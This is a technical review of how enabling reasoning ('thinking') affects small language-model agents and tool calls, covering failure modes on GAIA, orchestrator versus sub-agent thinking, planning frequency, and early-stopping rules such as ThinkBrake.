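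In one of the revised pairs, thinking prevented thrashing. The task was to find what the character Teal'c replies to "Isn't that hot?" in a YouTube video. With thinking off, the agent called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times, getting an empty result each time. With thinking on, it recognised that it had no such tool, ran one web search and found the reply, "Extremely".

The surrounding program was partly at fault because it returned an empty result, which looks like a search that found nothing. An error message listing the available tools would have made the problem clear to the model. Checking each tool name against a list before running the call is a simple guard against tool hallucination, whether thinking is on or off.

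### Non-termination

The video run also counts as non-termination, which means the agent didn't produce a final answer before reaching a limit on steps or tokens. The example with thinking on comes from a question about a photograph of a person holding a book, from the Whitney Museum's collection. The question asks which military unit the book's author joined in 1813. With thinking off, the agent searched three times and answered correctly. With thinking on, it searched 15 times, hit the call limit and returned a placeholder as its answer.

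Without some limit, an agent like this could run indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless runs to loops that no effective limit covers. For example, a program may cap one kind of step but still let the agent repeat another. Common agent frameworks include a limit on turns. OpenAI's framework raises an error when the agent exceeds that limit, which stops the spending but leaves the user with no answer.

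The choice of limit also affects how often an agent seems unable to stop. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) varied the limit for an agent running on DeepSeek V4-Flash, a much larger model. On a set of 148 questions, 62 runs used up a limit of 10 calls without answering, but only 3 used up a limit of 30. When the limit was loose enough, the agent averaged about 11 turns. A limit of 15 may therefore end some runs while the agent is still making progress. This seems less likely for the Whitney question, which took three searches with thinking turned off, but confirming it would require a rerun with a higher limit.

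A program can still get an answer from these runs by prompting the model for one before ending them. In *PowerBench* (2026), a test of agents on questions about power systems, the program switches off all tools at the limit and tells the model to give its best answer from the evidence it has. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a similar procedure that also starts when the token budget is nearly used up and the agent has not yet proposed an answer.

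The best measurement of how much a forced answer helps comes from mathematics problems solved without tools. *Budget Internalization* (2026) capped responses to questions from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, at 4,216 tokens in total. Accuracy was 0.6% when the model had to finish by itself and 9.4% when the program cut off the reasoning and asked for an answer. Some models need this help even on a single question. In *Show Your Work*, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on hit its token limit on 180 questions and gave no readable answer to 88 of them.

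The value of forcing an agent to answer depends on what it has already found. After 15 bad searches, the model may only be able to guess. But in the genetics workflow, Guo and colleagues found six cases in which the model finished the work and then kept making calls until it reached its limit of 200. Their program checked the files on disk, found the finished output and marked the step as a success.

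### Output-format drift

Output-format drift means giving an answer in a form other than the one requested. One GAIA task is to give the International Olympic Committee country code of the country that sent the fewest athletes to the 1928 Summer Olympics. The agent answered "CUB", for Cuba, with thinking off, but returned a heading with thinking on.

GAIA's strict grading makes this a serious mistake. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) counts an answer as a format failure only if its content is at least partly right and the grader rejects its form. That distinction matters here because a heading alone doesn't show whether the agent had found Cuba. If it hadn't, the underlying failure was in the search.

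For the Olympics question, a validator could require exactly three capital letters. It would reject the heading and accept "CUB", but it would also accept a wrong code such as "FRA". *PowerBench* checks each answer against a template for the question and, if the form is wrong, sends the model the error and lets it try once more. A model that has used up its tool or time limit gets no second attempt, so searching too long can also prevent it from correcting the format.

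Some programs go further and prevent the model from producing any text that breaks the required form. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested this on small models and found that it made more answers valid but turned some errors into well-formed wrong answers. Replacing one kind of error with the other doesn't affect the GAIA score, because both score zero, but a user is less likely to notice a well-formed wrong answer than a stray heading.

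Another option is to repair the answer afterwards. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) has a model reread the run and list at least ten variants of the answer, with different number formats, abbreviations and capitalisation. This may satisfy an exact-match grader, but a user who asked for one country code still needs the program to pick one. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent rewrite can damage a correct answer by dropping a name or making a precise answer vaguer. Its program therefore replaces the original only when fixed rules indicate that the error is only in the form of the answer, such as a "yes" that should be a "no".

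Thinking can also help an agent follow instructions about its answer. One GAIA prompt contains several easy questions and an instruction to ignore them and write only the word "Guava", which the agent followed only with thinking on. Thinking also helped the agent use the right units when asked how many thousand hours a runner would need to reach the Moon at record marathon pace. Without thinking, it answered in hours, a mistake that a validator checking only for a number would have missed.

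## Thinking in the planner, in the helpers or in both

The revised study by Żywot and colleagues, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (in circulation by April 2026), compared all four placements of thinking in a rebuilt agent. With an 8B model in every role, accuracy on GAIA was 12.7% without thinking, 15.8% with thinking only in the sub-agents, 23.0% with thinking only in the orchestrator, and 24.8% with thinking in both.

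### The rebuilt agent

The new orchestrator is Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B, and the sub-agents have 1.7B, 8B or 32B parameters. One sub-agent searches the web, one writes and runs Python code, and one reads attached files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. Each gets a short task description and writes a single response. Sub-agents communicate only with the orchestrator.

The old agent kept its notes in a mind map, which the orchestrator had to call as a tool. The new program keeps them automatically in a structured memory. The orchestrator first writes an analysis of the question and a plan. At each later turn, it gets a fresh prompt instead of the full transcript. The prompt contains the question, that analysis and a brief record of every completed step, listing the tool, the goal and a summary of the result.

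For comparison, the researchers ran a "direct" agent, in which one model calls all the tools and rereads the whole history at every turn.

The revised study covers five benchmarks: GAIA, GPQA (198 questions), AIME (60), MuSiQue and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The researchers used 200 questions each from MuSiQue, where answers combine facts from several documents, and HLE, which has expert-level questions from many fields.

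### Accuracy by placement

These are the scores, in percent, with Qwen3-8B in every role.

| Where thinking is on | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Everywhere | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |

Orchestrator thinking raised scores substantially on three of the five benchmarks. On AIME, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 33. The table has no error bars, but treating the scores as separate samples gives approximate 95% intervals for the gains of 2.1 to 18.5 points on GAIA, 6.4 to 25.9 on GPQA and 18.8 to 51.2 on AIME. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the January table. The scores on MuSiQue and HLE changed by six questions and one question, which could easily be chance.

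Some of the AIME gain is unrelated to running an agent. The same 8B model with no tools improved from 18.3% to 36.7% when thinking was enabled, as we'd expect on competition mathematics. On GPQA, thinking also seems to have helped by preventing pointless tool use. Without thinking, the agent scored slightly lower than the bare model (42.4% against 44.9%).

The effect of thinking in the sub-agents is harder to see. Thinking only in the sub-agents led to five more correct answers on GAIA, three more on AIME and six more on MuSiQue, but one fewer on GPQA and two fewer on HLE, for a net gain of 11 out of 823 questions. Żywot and colleagues describe the benefit as limited or negative, which is fair, though the results are also consistent with a small real benefit.

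When the orchestrator was already thinking, letting the sub-agents think too added three correct answers on GAIA and two on MuSiQue. The other scores didn't change. For GPQA this was almost guaranteed, because the thinking orchestrator made only five tool calls across the whole benchmark, so the sub-agents had very little to do. The useful evidence on sub-agents therefore comes mainly from GAIA and MuSiQue, where thinking in both roles did no visible harm.

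### Time and tool calls

Thinking in the orchestrator cut the average number of turns from 3.6 to 2.0 and tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Once it had a plan, the orchestrator needed fewer corrective steps. Thinking in the sub-agents left the number of turns roughly unchanged, at 3.8, and added a block of reasoning to each of about 2.9 calls.

The table shows the mean time per question in seconds, on two H100 GPUs.

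| Where thinking is on | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Sub-agents only | 21.0 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator only | 14.9 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Everywhere | 24.8 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 10.6 |

Orchestrator thinking added only 0.6 seconds on average, while sub-agent thinking added 6.1. Żywot and colleagues say orchestrator thinking added so little time because planning saved tool calls. It slowed the agent on GAIA (by 5.4 seconds), GPQA and AIME, but the time it saved on MuSiQue and HLE brought the average down.

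The tool-call figures appear to come from GAIA alone. If so, the agent made 447 calls on GAIA's 165 questions without thinking (2.7 each) and 483 with sub-agent thinking (2.9 each). It would also mean that the well-documented fall in calls occurred on the benchmark where orchestrator thinking added the most time. A developer building a GAIA-like agent can expect planning to add several seconds per question.

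Thinking in both the orchestrator and the sub-agents was faster on average than thinking in the sub-agents only, because an orchestrator that thinks calls them less often. On GAIA, however, it was the slowest setting. It took 9.9 seconds longer than thinking in the orchestrator only and gave three more correct answers.

The researchers calculated these times by dividing the total run time by the number of questions. If the program worked on several questions at once, a user would wait longer for one answer than the time shown in the table.

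Researchers also disagree about whether small models need sub-agents at all. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) found that single agents gave small models the best balance of performance and cost, and that routing work among several agents added overhead for limited gains. The GAIA accuracy here fits that finding. With thinking on, the direct 8B agent scored 21.8%, answering two fewer questions correctly than the agent with sub-agents. But the direct agent was also slower, which doesn't fit the finding. It took 52.8 seconds per question, compared with 14.9 for the agent with sub-agents. Much of that difference probably comes from how much text each agent had to reread.

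### How the context grows

In a direct agent, the prompt at turn $n$ contains everything that came before:

$$\text{prompt}_n = [\text{sys}, \text{user}, a_1, t_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}, t_{n-1}]$$

Here "sys" and "user" are the instructions and the question, $a_i$ is the model's response at turn $i$, and $t_i$ is the tool's output. Each prompt is longer than the last by one response and one result. If the opening prompt has $P$ tokens and each turn adds $d$, the model reads this many prompt tokens over $N$ turns:

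$$NP + \frac{d\,N(N-1)}{2}$$

Suppose the opening prompt has 500 tokens and each turn adds 1,000. The first three prompts have 500, 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, for a total of 4,500. Over 15 turns the total is 112,500, which is 25 times as many tokens for five times as many turns. When an agent keeps making unproductive calls until it hits a call limit, the total number of tokens it reads therefore grows much faster than the number of calls.

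Structured memory replaces the 1,000 tokens with a short record. If each record took 100 tokens, 15 turns would need 18,000 prompt tokens, plus whatever the initial plan adds to each prompt.

Thinking can raise or lower total token usage. If the reasoning stays in the history, it makes each turn longer, but thinking can also reduce the number of turns. In the example, four turns that add 1,000 tokens each require 8,000 prompt tokens, while two turns that add 1,500 each require 2,500. In the direct 8B agent, the added length had the larger effect, and thinking nearly doubled total usage (prompts and output together), from 10,100 tokens per question to 19,500. With structured memory, usage stayed between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens wherever thinking was on.

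An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time from the agent with orchestrator-only thinking, doesn't support the idea that shorter prompts also made the agent more accurate. Without structured memory, which shortens the prompts, accuracy fell by only two questions on GAIA and rose from 14.0% to 18.0% on MuSiQue, the two benchmarks that depend most on searching. It fell much more on AIME, from 55.0% to 36.7%, and on GPQA, from 58.6% to 50.5%. A GPQA run with almost no tool calls has very little history to shorten, so longer prompts probably don't explain the loss there.

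Żywot and colleagues say that long chains of reasoning need the accumulated context. A simpler explanation may be that the memory carries the opening analysis into later prompts, which in effect gives the model a second attempt at the problem while it can see its first. Without the memory, the AIME and GPQA scores are almost exactly those of the 8B model thinking with no tools (36.7% and 50.0%). Nobody has tested this explanation.

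### Why the two versions differ

In January, full thinking lowered the scores of three of the five models, and both thinking settings increased tool calls. In the revised study, full thinking gave the best GAIA score, and orchestrator thinking cut tool calls by more than half.

The choice of models may explain most of the difference in accuracy results between the January and revised studies. In January, thinking most clearly harmed the 4B model, which the revised study doesn't use as an orchestrator. The 8B model gained from full thinking both times, by 6.1 points in January and 12.1 in the revision. It also gained from planner-only thinking, by 2.4 points in January and 10.3 in the revision, but the standard error of the difference between those two gains is about 5.5 points. The 32B model got four fewer questions right with full thinking in January, while the direct 32B agent got four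 more right with thinking in the revised study. These results are compatible with thinking having had a similar effect on the 8B and 32B models in both studies.

The absence of the 4B model can't explain why thinking now reduces tool calls, since in January it increased them for the 8B agent too. The new memory accounts for some of the change, because taking notes no longer counts as a tool call. But the mind map made up at most 29.4% of the old 8B agent's calls, so leaving those out isn't enough to turn a rise into a 59% fall.

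The sub-agents changed as well. Żywot and colleagues blamed part of the failure in the January run about the 1928 Olympics on thinking sub-agents. These returned long, structured reports without the one fact the planner needed, so the planner kept calling them. A sub-agent that handles a short task in a single turn may be less prone to this. But calls also rose in January when only the planner was thinking.

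January's agent also had no file inspector. Removing the inspector from the new agent cut its GAIA accuracy from 23.0% to 16.4%, a loss of 11 questions. That is more than half of the 17-question gap between the old and new 8B agents with planner-only thinking. But the new agent had the inspector in its runs without thinking and scored only 12.7%, so the tool alone isn't enough to reach the higher score. In one of those runs, the orchestrator read a table of shops twice and returned nothing. With thinking, it worked out in advance that it needed to compare each shop's revenue with its rent.

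No experiment separates these causes. Running a 4B orchestrator in the new agent would test whether thinking still harms the weakest planner. Adding a file inspector to the old agent would show how much of the 8B model's improvement came from better tools.

### Larger planners and larger helpers

Larger helpers made little difference on GAIA when the planner used thinking, which is roughly what we would expect if the planner is the weak point. With a thinking 8B planner, accuracy was 23.0% with 1.7B helpers, 23.0% with 8B and 23.6% with 32B. When thinking was off, helper size seemed to matter more, with accuracy of 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Żywot and colleagues conclude that a good plan compensates for weak helpers.

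Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested the same idea with better controls in *Think Big, Search Small*. Their planner splits a question into simple sub-questions, helpers search for the answers, and the same 32B model always writes the final response, so differences in writing can't affect the comparison. They ran 3,869 questions four times each. With 1.7B helpers, replacing a 1.7B planner with the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised exact-match accuracy from 27.9% to 39.2%. Then replacing the helpers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash too added only 2.6 points.

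In one of their examples, a bad plan made a helper's correct answer useless. The task was to find an earl's paternal grandmother. The 1.7B planner first asked for his mother instead of his father. The helper correctly found the mother, and the planner went on to trace the wrong side of the family.

But most of the planner's advantage appeared at sizes above 8B. With 1.7B helpers, moving from a 1.7B to an 8B planner added 1.7 points, and upgrading the helpers to 8B as well added another 2.1. Based on these results, a developer who can't run anything larger than 8B has little reason to give the planner all the capacity. The study varied model size rather than thinking, so it is only indirect evidence for limiting thinking to the planner.

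Cai and colleagues' tests suggest why thinking might do so little for a helper. An untrained 1.7B helper searched just once in 99.8% of its tasks, while a much stronger model searched again in about 40%. Reasoning could plausibly help a model judge whether its first search was good enough. The single-turn helpers in the revised GAIA study never make that judgement, because the orchestrator decides whether to search again.

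### How often to plan

Even when an orchestrator has thinking switched on, the question of how often it should think remains open. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) varied how often Llama models planned in *Learning When to Plan*, first released in September 2025. The models wrote a short plan in a marked block before an action, and the plan stayed in the prompt until a new one replaced it. This differs from Qwen's thinking mode, but it raises the same question of when extra text is worth writing.

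Their framework compares the value of a new plan with the value of keeping the old one:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's context at step $t$, $p_t$ the new plan, $p_{t-1}$ the old one, and $V$ the agent's expected future reward. Planning is worthwhile when this advantage exceeds its cost in tokens, time and instability. The instability cost is assumed to be proportional to $f_p(1-\bar{Q}_p)$, where $f_p$ is how often the agent plans and $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans. Frequent planning should therefore do the most damage to a model that plans badly. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and the agents never calculate it.

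The main tests used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 100 runs per setting. An untrained 70B model earned a reward of 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning every four steps gave a modest gain, but planning at every step lost most of that gain and used more than three times as many tokens.

Results from a second environment suggest why. The agent had to find its way through a partly hidden network of nodes, and the researchers counted how often it returned to the node it had been on two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so the problem seems to be constantly changing plans rather than planning itself.

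The results for small models are less encouraging. Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse on Crafter the more it planned, as the instability formula predicts for poor plans. This looks closer to the January result for Qwen3-4B than to the revised result for Qwen3-8B, although Crafter, a survival game with many small moves, is very different from answering a question with two or three searches.

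Training changed the results. Paglieri and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning and compared each agent with one trained the same way but without plans.

| Training of the 8B model | Reward, never plans | Reward, chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
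| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The freedom to plan made the 8B agent worse when it had no examples to learn from, even after reinforcement learning. After learning from examples, it slightly outscored the 70B model's best setting and used 85% fewer tokens. Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3.5-9B, using its actual reasoning mode. They took successful runs, deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn and checked whether the model would still choose the same actions. A block of reasoning was sometimes enough for only the next action and sometimes for several more turns.

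They used this to train the model to skip reasoning it didn't need. A block of reasoning counted as unnecessary if removing it barely lowered the probability of the current action and every later one. Compared with ordinary training, this cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks, and success rates differed by at most 1.4 points. The trained agent acted without reasoning on 70% of turns in a simulated science lab, 56% in an online shop and 52% in a set of everyday apps.

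On the search benchmark, which is the closest of the four to GAIA, it skipped reasoning on only 6% of turns. Most of the saving there came from shorter reasoning. A rule that lets the planner think once at the start and then act might therefore suit a shopping agent much better than a research agent. Prompting was again a poor substitute for training. When Cheng and colleagues told the untrained model that it could skip reasoning, its token use hardly changed on three benchmarks and rose on the search one.

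### Planning and precise actions

The case for thinking only in the planner depends on whether choosing a step and carrying it out are different skills. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested these skills separately in a simulated home, with models that see through a virtual camera. In the planning task, the agent could call ready-made movement commands, so it only had to choose the right sequence. In the alignment task, it stood near a visible object and had to turn the camera to centre the object. In the navigation task, it had to get within a metre of an object on the far side of the room.

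Peng and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Opus with thinking on and off. Thinking improved the models' results in planning and in describing what the camera showed, but lowered their success rates in alignment and navigation. The researchers suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple actions.

The revised GAIA study found the same division between orchestrator and sub-agents, but the two cases are only loosely comparable, because both models are large and turning a camera by the right number of degrees is very different from writing a search query. Reasoning also does not always go with poor control. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the best of the 15 models at alignment and succeeded 64% of the time, compared with under 8% for GPT-4o.

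## How the length of reasoning changes a single tool call

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in a single tool call than in a whole agent run. In a whole run, reasoning can change the first search query, which changes the results the agent reads and everything it does next, so it is hard to tell which block of reasoning caused a failure. In a single-call test, the model gets a request and some function descriptions and responds once, and a program grades the response. Researchers can also cut the same reasoning short at different points and see how the call changes.

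In these tests, about two dozen words of reasoning helped small models a lot, but several hundred tokens often hurt them. Models trained to reason sometimes reach a correct call and then change it, and no practical method for stopping the reasoning early has yet recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Single-call tests leave out most of what an agent does. The model never sees a tool result, so it can't correct a bad call, search again or get stuck searching. If every task requires a call, it can't skip one either. These tests are therefore evidence about how well a model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, but much weaker evidence about skipped verification, thrashing or non-termination.

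### A sweep from 0 to 512 tokens

Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, gave three small models 200 tasks from BFCL version 3. In each task, the model had to choose one of two to four functions and supply its arguments. With a reasoning budget of zero, the prompt told the model to write the call immediately. With a larger budget, the prompt told it to think step by step, and the program cut off the reasoning at the cap. The program then added a line introducing the function call, and the model completed the call. Qi always took the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

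The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

All three models did best with 32 tokens of reasoning. With this much reasoning, the 1.5B model solved 60 tasks it had failed without reasoning, but failed 20 it had previously solved. At 256 tokens, both Qwen models scored far below their results without reasoning, while Phi-3-mini still scored well above its result without reasoning. For each model, the drop from 32 to 256 tokens is much too large to be due to chance.

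The best budget may be even shorter. With 16 tokens, the 1.5B model scored 71.5% and the 7B model 84.5%.

Qi also sorted the 1.5B model's errors by type, again as percentages of all 200 tasks.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
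| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

Brief reasoning helped the model choose which function to call. In one example, the model wrote that it could use Heron's formula to find a triangle's area, then called the function for Heron's formula.

Short reasoning did not help the 1.5B model with arguments. When the model chose the right function, it got the arguments wrong 31% of the time without reasoning and 33% of the time with 32 tokens of reasoning. The overall share of argument errors rose because the model chose the right function more often. With 256 tokens, the error rate after choosing the right function was 52%, so long reasoning went with worse results in both choosing the function and filling in its arguments.

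### Naming the function first

If brief reasoning mainly helps a model pick a function, the prompt can ask for that choice directly. Qi's template has the model write a function name and its key arguments in at most 30 tokens before it writes the call. The prompt ends just after the word "Function:", so the model has to write the name first. The template requires no training.

The 1.5B model scored 64.0% with the template and the 7B model 83.0%, almost the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. The final calls contained no invented functions, compared with 2.5% for the 1.5B model with free reasoning. The template doesn't rule out invention, since the models wrote an invalid name in it in 0.5% and 1.5% of cases. Because 16 tokens of free reasoning gave higher accuracy, the main reason to use the template is to avoid invented functions without searching for the best token budget.

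Constrained decoding completely prevents invented functions. After the model reasons, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each function name on the list and writes the most probable one into the call. The model then fills in the arguments. With this method and 32 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model scored 62.5%, close to the template's score, but the 7B model scored only 63.5%.

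All of the 7B model's failures under this constraint were in the arguments. Qi's explanation is that inserting the name as fixed text disturbs what the model writes next. Insertion alone shouldn't matter, because a model's predictions depend on the preceding tokens and not on who wrote them. However, the inserted text may have split into different tokens from those the model would have produced. If so, the loss comes from how Qi implemented the constraint, and another implementation might avoid it.

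### Did long reasoning mislead the models?

Qi concludes that long reasoning misdirects the model. On one task about the weather, the 1.5B model chose the right function after 32 tokens of reasoning, but after 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which wasn't on the list of functions. Thinking longer about the weather seems unlikely to lead to photosynthesis, so the model may instead have finished with the weather and started writing about another problem.

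The Qwen models had plenty of room to do this because they never stopped before the cap, on any task or at any budget. Choosing among two to four functions rarely needs 512 tokens, so at the long budgets the models probably kept writing after the useful reasoning had ended. In Qi's examples, the 7B model drifted in a similar way during the call itself, beginning a new prompt from an imaginary human instead of writing the arguments.

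Phi-3-mini fits this explanation too. With a cap of 256 tokens, it stopped early on 68% of tasks and wrote 184 tokens on average. It lost accuracy as the budget grew, but much less than the Qwen models did.

Qi replies that the cap can't have pushed the Qwen models past their natural stopping point, because they don't have one. On this view, the fall in accuracy reflects worse reasoning. But a model can run out of useful things to write without producing the token that ends its text, so the reply isn't conclusive.

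Qi also checked whether the long reasoning had pushed the formatting instructions too far back. On 100 tasks, repeating the instructions just before the call raised accuracy from 63% to 75% with 32 tokens of reasoning, but lowered it from 22% to 15% with 256. This is good evidence against a formatting problem, but it doesn't rule out drift, since a reminder about format wouldn't bring the model back to the original request.

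The constrained-decoding results give another reason to doubt that reasoning made the model favor a different function. After 256 tokens of free reasoning, the 1.5B model called the wrong listed function on 28.0% of tasks. When the program limited it to the listed names, it never picked a wrong one, and its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 58.0%. If the reasoning had made it favor another function, it should still have picked that function from the list. The 7B model also picked the right function every time but reached only 33.5% accuracy, so the long reasoning was still causing errors in the arguments it passed to the function.

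A direct test would be to cut off each block of reasoning where it first strays from the request, then regenerate the tool call. If accuracy recovered, the extra text would be the cause of the errors.

The results also come from models that were not trained to reason at length. Qi notes that models with that training may do best with far more than 32 tokens. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about Qwen3's thinking mode, which the GAIA studies used.

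### Stopping at the best moment, in hindsight

Song and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, studied a model that does have this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They looked for cases in which the model reached a valid call while reasoning and then replaced it with a wrong one. In a hotel booking, for example, the model correctly set the room type to "suite with queen size bed", then kept reasoning and shortened it to "suite". Another request used the word "perimeter" for a circle, and the model went back and forth over whether the user had made a mistake.

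The researchers measured how often stopping earlier would have helped by ending the reasoning after each sentence and having the model write its call from there. They counted a task as solved if any of these calls was correct. On BFCL's non-live split, whose tasks the benchmark's developers wrote, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 94.2%. Stopping at the best point also used 87% fewer thinking tokens.

Developers can't use this method, called oracle stopping, because it needs the correct answer to find the best moment to stop. It also gives the model many attempts at each task. If a model had a 30% chance of success at each of five independent stopping points, it would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The real stopping points aren't independent, because they share most of their text, but luck probably accounts for some of the gain.

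The starting score is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, the same model with full thinking scores 89.6% on the same split. Measured from that score, the gain would be 4.6 points instead of 8.4.

### A rule for stopping early

ThinkBrake is the researchers' attempt to stop at a good moment without knowing the answer. At the end of each sentence, the program compares the probability of the marker that closes the thinking block, $m$, with the probability of the most likely next token, $y_t^\star$. It stops the reasoning if

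$$\log \frac{p(y_t^\star \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(m \mid x, y_{<t})} \le \tau$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far and $\tau$ is a threshold. Oh and colleagues set the threshold to 0.25, so the program stops once the top token is at most about 1.28 times as probable as the marker. If the top token has a probability of 40%, the marker needs at least 31%.

The rule uses a ratio because a small difference can be misleading. Suppose the top token has a probability of 5% and the marker 1%. They differ by only four percentage points, but the model is five times as likely to continue with that token as to stop. When the rule used the difference instead, it often stopped too early, and accuracy on the non-live split fell from 89.6% to 75.9%.

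The table compares full thinking, ThinkBrake and no thinking. The live split consists of requests from real users.

| Model | Split | Full thinking | ThinkBrake | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Non-live | 84.9% | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Non-live | 89.6% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Non-live | 89.8% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Live | 74.1% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
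| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Live | 82.9% | 82.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Live | 80.9% | 78.4% | 76.9% |

For the 4B model, the rule left accuracy almost unchanged and saved 25% of thinking tokens on the non-live split and 15% on the live one. The live result is the fairer test because the researchers chose the threshold using the non-live tasks. The rule saved more tokens for the 1.7B and 8B models, between 52% and 64%, but their scores fell by 2.3 to 3.1 points. The paper nevertheless describes the rule as maintaining or improving accuracy for these models too.

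Other stopping methods also performed poorly. NoWait, which prevents the model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm", cut the 4B model's thinking by more than half but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the non-live split and 0.7 on the live one. Another method stops the thinking when the model is confident that it would begin a tool call. On non-live tasks that required several calls and a choice of functions, this lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 51.5%, possibly because the model was ready to start the first call before it had worked out the others.

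### When removing thinking hurts

Removing thinking made little difference on the non-live split but lowered all three models' scores by 4.0 to 7.4 points on the live split. A developer who tested only on the non-live tasks could conclude that thinking was unnecessary and then see worse results with real users.

The 4B model's non-live score also combines two opposite effects. Without thinking, its accuracy on tasks that needed only one call rose from 85.6% to 88.7% when one function was available and from 95.5% to 98.0% when it had to choose among several. But its accuracy on tasks that needed several calls at once fell from 93.5% to 79.5% with one function and from 90.5% to 83.0% with several to choose from.

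This may be evidence that thinking helps a model divide a request into steps, as it did for the orchestrator in the revised GAIA study. But the 4B model here always thinks before it answers, so it may have done badly partly because an empty thinking block was unfamiliar. Qwen trained the 1.7B and 8B models to work with thinking off, and their scores barely fell on the same tasks.

The results without thinking also cast doubt on Qi's starting scores. On BFCL's non-live tasks with one call and several functions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 94.0% without thinking. On the same type of task, Qi got 40.5% from the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen3 models are newer, but a gap this wide suggests that something in Qi's prompt or grading held the scores down. If so, the 32 tokens may have helped partly by letting the model handle the prompt better.

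### Why stopping rules gain so little

The revised paper, also titled *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2026), tests the rule on six models. The researchers chose the thresholds on mathematics problems this time, so the tool tasks are a fairer test. They averaged accuracy over eight BFCL categories and two from Meta-Tool, a benchmark for choosing tools.

| Model | Full thinking | ThinkBrake | Change in thinking tokens |
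|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 84.8% | 86.2% | −22.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.1% | 81.5% | −9.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 79.3% | −10.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 79.9% | −6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 52.2% | 45.7% | −12.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 78.7% | 78.6% | −2.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved, and more than half of its gain came from two questions. The average weights every category equally, even though some are small. Judging by the percentages, one live category has only 24 questions, and the model went from 19 correct answers to 21 there. The small losses of the other Qwen3 models are just as uncertain. The fall for DeepSeek-R1-7B is more convincing because it includes drops of more than 10 points in both non-live single-call categories.

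On competition mathematics, Song and colleagues found that when the rule failed, it usually stopped too late. With the rule, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 16 problems wrong that it could have got right by stopping at the best moment. In 14 of these, the model reached the right answer, then reasoned its way to a wrong one before the end marker became probable enough for the rule to stop it. A high probability of the end marker is therefore an unreliable sign that the answer is correct.

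The shortened reasoning may be more useful as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 1,348 pairs of mathematics responses to prefer the versions ThinkBrake produced. Even with the rule off, thinking then fell by 16.6% on non-live BFCL tasks and 10.5% on live ones. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on the non-live tasks and rose by 1.1 points on the live ones.

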